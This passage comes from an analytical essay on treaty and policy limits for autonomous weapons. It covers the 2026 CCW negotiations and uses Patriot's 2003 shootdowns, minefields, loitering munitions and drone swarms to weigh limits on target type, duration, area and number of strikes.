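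On the last day in September, Türkiye, which opposes a treaty, stated that wherever the report uses "must", the word only reflects obligations each state already has, and that these differ for states like itself that have not joined Additional Protocol I. The United States has not joined it either. Türkiye's statement inadvertently strengthened the ICRC's case, because it showed that existing law does not place quite the same obligations on every state. Türkiye added that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

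This does not show that a treaty would work better. A treaty agreed by consensus might write weak limits into law, and states that dislike it could stay out. But clarity benefits even governments that want no new duties, and the United States has at times acted on that view. It and several allies proposed draft articles on autonomous weapons in 2023, and in 2025 it submitted a version with ten other states, including Australia, Japan, Poland and the United Kingdom. The title includes the phrase "prohibitions and other regulatory measures on the basis of international humanitarian law", and the sponsors were willing to write rules down as long as the rules stayed within that law.

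The Pentagon also sets limits in its own policy. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires testing to ensure that autonomous weapons complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the engagement or ask an operator for further input. Like the UN draft, the directive gives no figures, but it ties time and area to what the commander intends, whereas III.7.B ties them to what people can anticipate and control. A commander may well intend a long operation over a wide area whose effects nobody can foresee.

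A directive is also easier to change than a treaty. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. No new version had appeared by late September, so the 2023 directive was still the published policy. Several of the directive's provisions resemble the ones that American diplomats had just helped to delete in Geneva, according to the same report.

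### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what the group should do next. Austria had argued in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Although the last-minute deletions disappointed it, Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol, the CCW's term for a binding treaty on one kind of weapon.

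On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had already proposed such negotiations, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Even if a few of those states do not belong to the CCW, the rest are a clear majority of its 128 members.

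*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter by an open supporter of a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the final night. By Thursday, delegates had bracketed the operative parts of the proposal to show that they had not agreed on them. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", and later an "instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included an offer to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both had been removed by half past three.

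The mandate adopted on 21 November is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Work will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Since the group decides by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation. The wording also no longer commits anyone to include restrictions, so the limits on target, duration, area and number of strikes could still be dropped during the next two years of drafting.

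States that want binding limits sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Neither Russia nor the United States has joined either treaty.

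## How far the limits work in four kinds of weapon

### Air defence: Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot system operated under several of the limits that the ICRC later recommended. Patriot is a ground-based radar and missile battery that can fire automatically. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, its task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no role against aircraft. Crews supervised the batteries, which guarded designated areas. The batteries still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

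The first was a British Tornado, on 22 March. The transponder that should have identified it as friendly had failed, and Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired in self-defence, and American investigators found that they had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A board of inquiry criticised the target profile because its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. It found the criteria "very broad" and said they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The software allowed a wider range of target types than the orders did.

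Commanders wanted another check before any further shots, so they kept the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this safeguard failed in April. Radar interference had produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

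An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the Army had trained its crews to trust the system. It had also cut their training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, although Hawley had warned of such accidents in an unpublished 1992 paper.

The limits on target type and area also did little to address the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, which Boulanin and colleagues would class as a control on the environment. It also wanted operators to have more control.

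After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. The Army began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. Yet in 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### Minefields: a fixed area without a time limit

A minefield stays where soldiers lay it, and each mine can explode only once. But an ordinary mine remains live until something sets it off or someone removes it, so people may come across it years after the war. In 1907 governments addressed part of this problem by agreeing that certain naval mines must become harmless when their users lose control of them.

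States first tried restricting landmines. The ICRC traces these restrictions from a 1980 protocol to a stricter one in 1996, which required fencing, monitoring and other protective measures, and included ways to limit how long mines stay active. Even so, most states banned anti-personnel mines a year later.

The landmine precedent is weaker evidence against time limits than it first appears. The ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, a 1996 study of conflicts since 1940, found that armed forces had rarely used these mines in accordance with international law. Fences and signs can't work if soldiers don't put them up or maintain them. The time limits in the 1996 protocol had also barely been tested before the ban. The history does show that a limit is likely to fail if it depends on soldiers' continued attention, especially after they leave. A timer inside the weapon doesn't depend on their attention,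 though it can malfunction.

Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and about 84% of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) reported that at least 1,955 people died. Landmine Monitor (2025), an annual survey, counted 6,279 casualties for 2024. These totals include victims of leftover shells and bombs, so they overstate the toll of mines alone.

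Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines, had 1,891 casualties in 2025. Syria had 1,602, an increase of more than half, as civilians returned home after the fall of the Assad government. A time limit would protect these returning civilians, because their footsteps could not set off a mine that had already switched itself off.

The ICRC credits the mine ban with a vast decrease in mine victims since 1997, but support for the ban has weakened. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the latest casualties partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty, citing regional security. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. The treaty still binds 162 countries.

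### Loitering munitions: more kinds of target and longer reach

Each loitering munition can strike only once, but the limits on targets and area have been loosening. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 models from manufacturers in ten states, including eight Israeli and four American models, and examined the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

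Bode and Watts worked from manufacturers' brochures, government statements, press reports and social media. They chose weapons from both established and newer producers, including some that had been used in combat and some that never entered service. Their counts therefore describe only this selection of loitering munitions. Open sources also contain more information about what a weapon can do than about what its operators let it do. Manufacturers may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to customers and play it down at the United Nations.

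The earliest loitering munitions were large drones for attacking radars, but since the early 2010s manufacturers have developed smaller ones that infantry can carry. Only three of the 24 models are mainly for attacking radars. The others are mainly for attacking armoured vehicles or soldiers and light vehicles, and 14 models can carry a fragmentation warhead meant to hit people. Manufacturers describe at least six as suitable for fighting in cities, where a weapon will apply its target profile to far more civilian objects than it would at sea.

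The range of these weapons is also growing, partly because aircraft can now launch some of them. The American company Kratos tested the release of a small Switchblade munition from one of its own drones, and said launching it this way extended the Switchblade's useful range "by orders of magnitude".

Very few of these weapons clearly choose their own targets. The Israeli Harpy can search for a radar signal and attack its source without further approval, although it is unclear whether any armed force has used it that way. Manufacturers say that most of the other models need an operator to choose or confirm the target, and in a majority the operator can also call off the strike. All 24 appear to have some automatic navigation, which does not by itself make a weapon autonomous.

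Russia has made wide use of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 in Ukraine. Bode and Watts left it out of their catalogue of 24 models, and analysts they cite say it flies to coordinates that someone has entered and cannot hit moving targets. Limits on autonomous weapons would not cover it in that form, even though it may do enormous damage. The catalogue does include the Russian Lancet-3 and KUB and the American Switchblade 300 and Phoenix Ghost, all of which had appeared in the war by early 2023. Bode and Watts found references to AI only for the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2, and they could not establish how much autonomy either side used in combat.

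The evidence from Libya is just as uncertain. In 2021 a UN panel suggested that Kargu-2 drones may have attacked fighters there without immediate human supervision. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that its autonomous technology was mostly for navigation. Outsiders can rarely settle this, because the wreckage may look the same whether the drone or an operator selected the target.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over these weapons may become "more nominal than meaningful" as their sensors take on more of the targeting. They urge states to limit duration and area by law, and to keep a person assessing each target in real time.

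### Swarms: small risks that add up

Limits on each weapon do not limit the total harm from many weapons. In the tightest setting of the invented example, one weapon had a 12% chance of meeting at least one civilian vehicle that matched its profile. A commander might send out 100 such weapons, each covering its own 10 square kilometres for half an hour and allowed one strike. If none of them meets a lawful target first, they will make about 12 wrong strikes on average, even though every weapon stays within its limits.

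If the errors are independent, the number of wrong strikes will usually fall between about 6 and 18. But 100 copies of the same software are unlikely to make independent errors. If one copy mistakes a new model of delivery van for a target, the others may too. In the extreme case, where either all the weapons make the error or none do, the average is still 12, but there is a 12% chance of 100 wrong strikes and an 88% chance of none. A commander who has seen several faultless missions could easily underestimate that risk.

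Patriot's record in Iraq illustrates both problems. About 60 batteries and 41,000 friendly flights gave the system, by the Defense Science Board's estimate, millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. Supervisors can also make the same error. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, so the pilot did not have several independent chances of rescue.

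A cap on the whole operation would directly limit the total number of strikes. The ICRC recommends limiting the number of strikes "in a single operation", whereas the UN draft of December 2025 refers to the engagements a weapon can undertake, which could be read as counting each drone separately. But if 100 drones share a limit of five strikes, they need a signal when the limit has been reached, and jamming could block it. Sending only five single-use drones sets the same limit without any communication.

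Drones that coordinate with one another may also behave as a group in ways that nobody could predict from the rules each drone follows, which the ICRC calls emergent behaviour. Since a commander could forecast only probabilities, the ICRC concludes that a complex swarm relying on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature. But that reason alone would also make artillery indiscriminate, since gunners rely on probabilities when they estimate where shells will fall. A better argument is that gunners know the spread of their shells from test firings, whereas testers may never have seen a swarm in the combination of circumstances it meets in battle.

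The law also forbids conducting a battle on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that a swarm that targets people could break this rule if it cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, because it might keep attacking them. The ICRC cites the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, who makes a similar argument about any autonomous weapon that cannot identify and spare such people.

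### Objections that the limits are too weak

Some critics think limits on time and area don't address the main danger of machine learning. Bode and Watts support such limits but also want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it could make individual strikes harder to predict and explain. This is broader than the ICRC's proposed ban, which would allow a machine-learning system if people could sufficiently understand the weapon's effects.

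A cap on strikes still limits the damage one weapon with opaque software can do, but the effects of a hidden error add up across many weapons. In the swarm example, if engineers had underestimated the false-match rate tenfold, the expected number of wrong strikes would rise from 12 to 71.

A ban on machine learning would not make targeting reliable either. Patriot's engagement software descended from an anti-missile system of the early 1970s, and Hawley describes it as "brittle", meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. But because the software was conventional, the British inquiry could examine the criteria that had matched a Tornado and say they should have been tighter. After an accident with a system that learned its own pattern, investigators may find no comparable list of criteria, so they would have more trouble identifying what to correct.

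Another complaint is that limits without numbers bind no one. Hawley's experience with American air-defence systems supports this. For roughly 20 years, the systems had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Hawley found that the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used them, because officials could consider it met as long as someone was sitting at the controls. A duty to limit duration could have as little effect if any duration satisfies it. An inspector can at least check a numerical limit, such as the one in the cluster-munitions treaty.

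### Objections that the limits cost too much

Other critics argue that the limits remove what makes autonomous weapons useful. An anti-radar drone is valuable partly because it can wait for a radar to switch on. If the enemy learns that the drone must land or destroy itself after half an hour, a radar crew can switch off for that long and then resume. The attacker still benefits while the radar is off, because it cannot guide missiles. The attacker can also send another drone after checking the area again, but this takes more drones and leaves periods when none is overhead. A small search area may also not contain the radar.

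Close human control can also make missile defence too slow. Despite his criticism of Patriot, Hawley thinks defence against a mass missile attack requires near-autonomous operation, because people could not approve each shot fast enough. He says the need for Air Force approval after the 2003 shootdowns "took Patriot out of the fight", since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get it. No more ballistic missiles came in that war, so the restriction was never tested.

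The objection that limits make a weapon less useful is stronger for some weapons than for others. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles loses little when it is restricted to a small area and short periods of automatic fire, but a drone that hunts for mobile radars loses much more. Claims of military necessity have been wrong before. The ICRC's 1996 study found that anti-personnel mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities, and senior commanders from various countries unanimously endorsed that conclusion. The five European states that have left the mine treaty evidently disagree, with Russia nearby.

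If proponents are right that autonomous weapons are more precise, strict limits might also push commanders towards cruder weapons. The ICRC replies that users of autonomous weapons know less about the target. It also distinguishes how reliably a weapon selects a target from how accurately it hits that target. Better guidance improves only accuracy. The interceptor that destroyed the F/A-18 was accurate in this sense, because it hit the object its seeker had found.

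That reply does not show that a person would have selected targets better. Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably so. American batteries made 11 engagements in all, and the other two targets were the friendly aircraft. To compare that record with human performance, investigators would need to know how often crews working without the software's classifications would have missed a real missile or fired at a friendly aircraft. The operators who mistook the F/A-18 for a missile are not an example of such a crew, because the system had already shown them a missile track.
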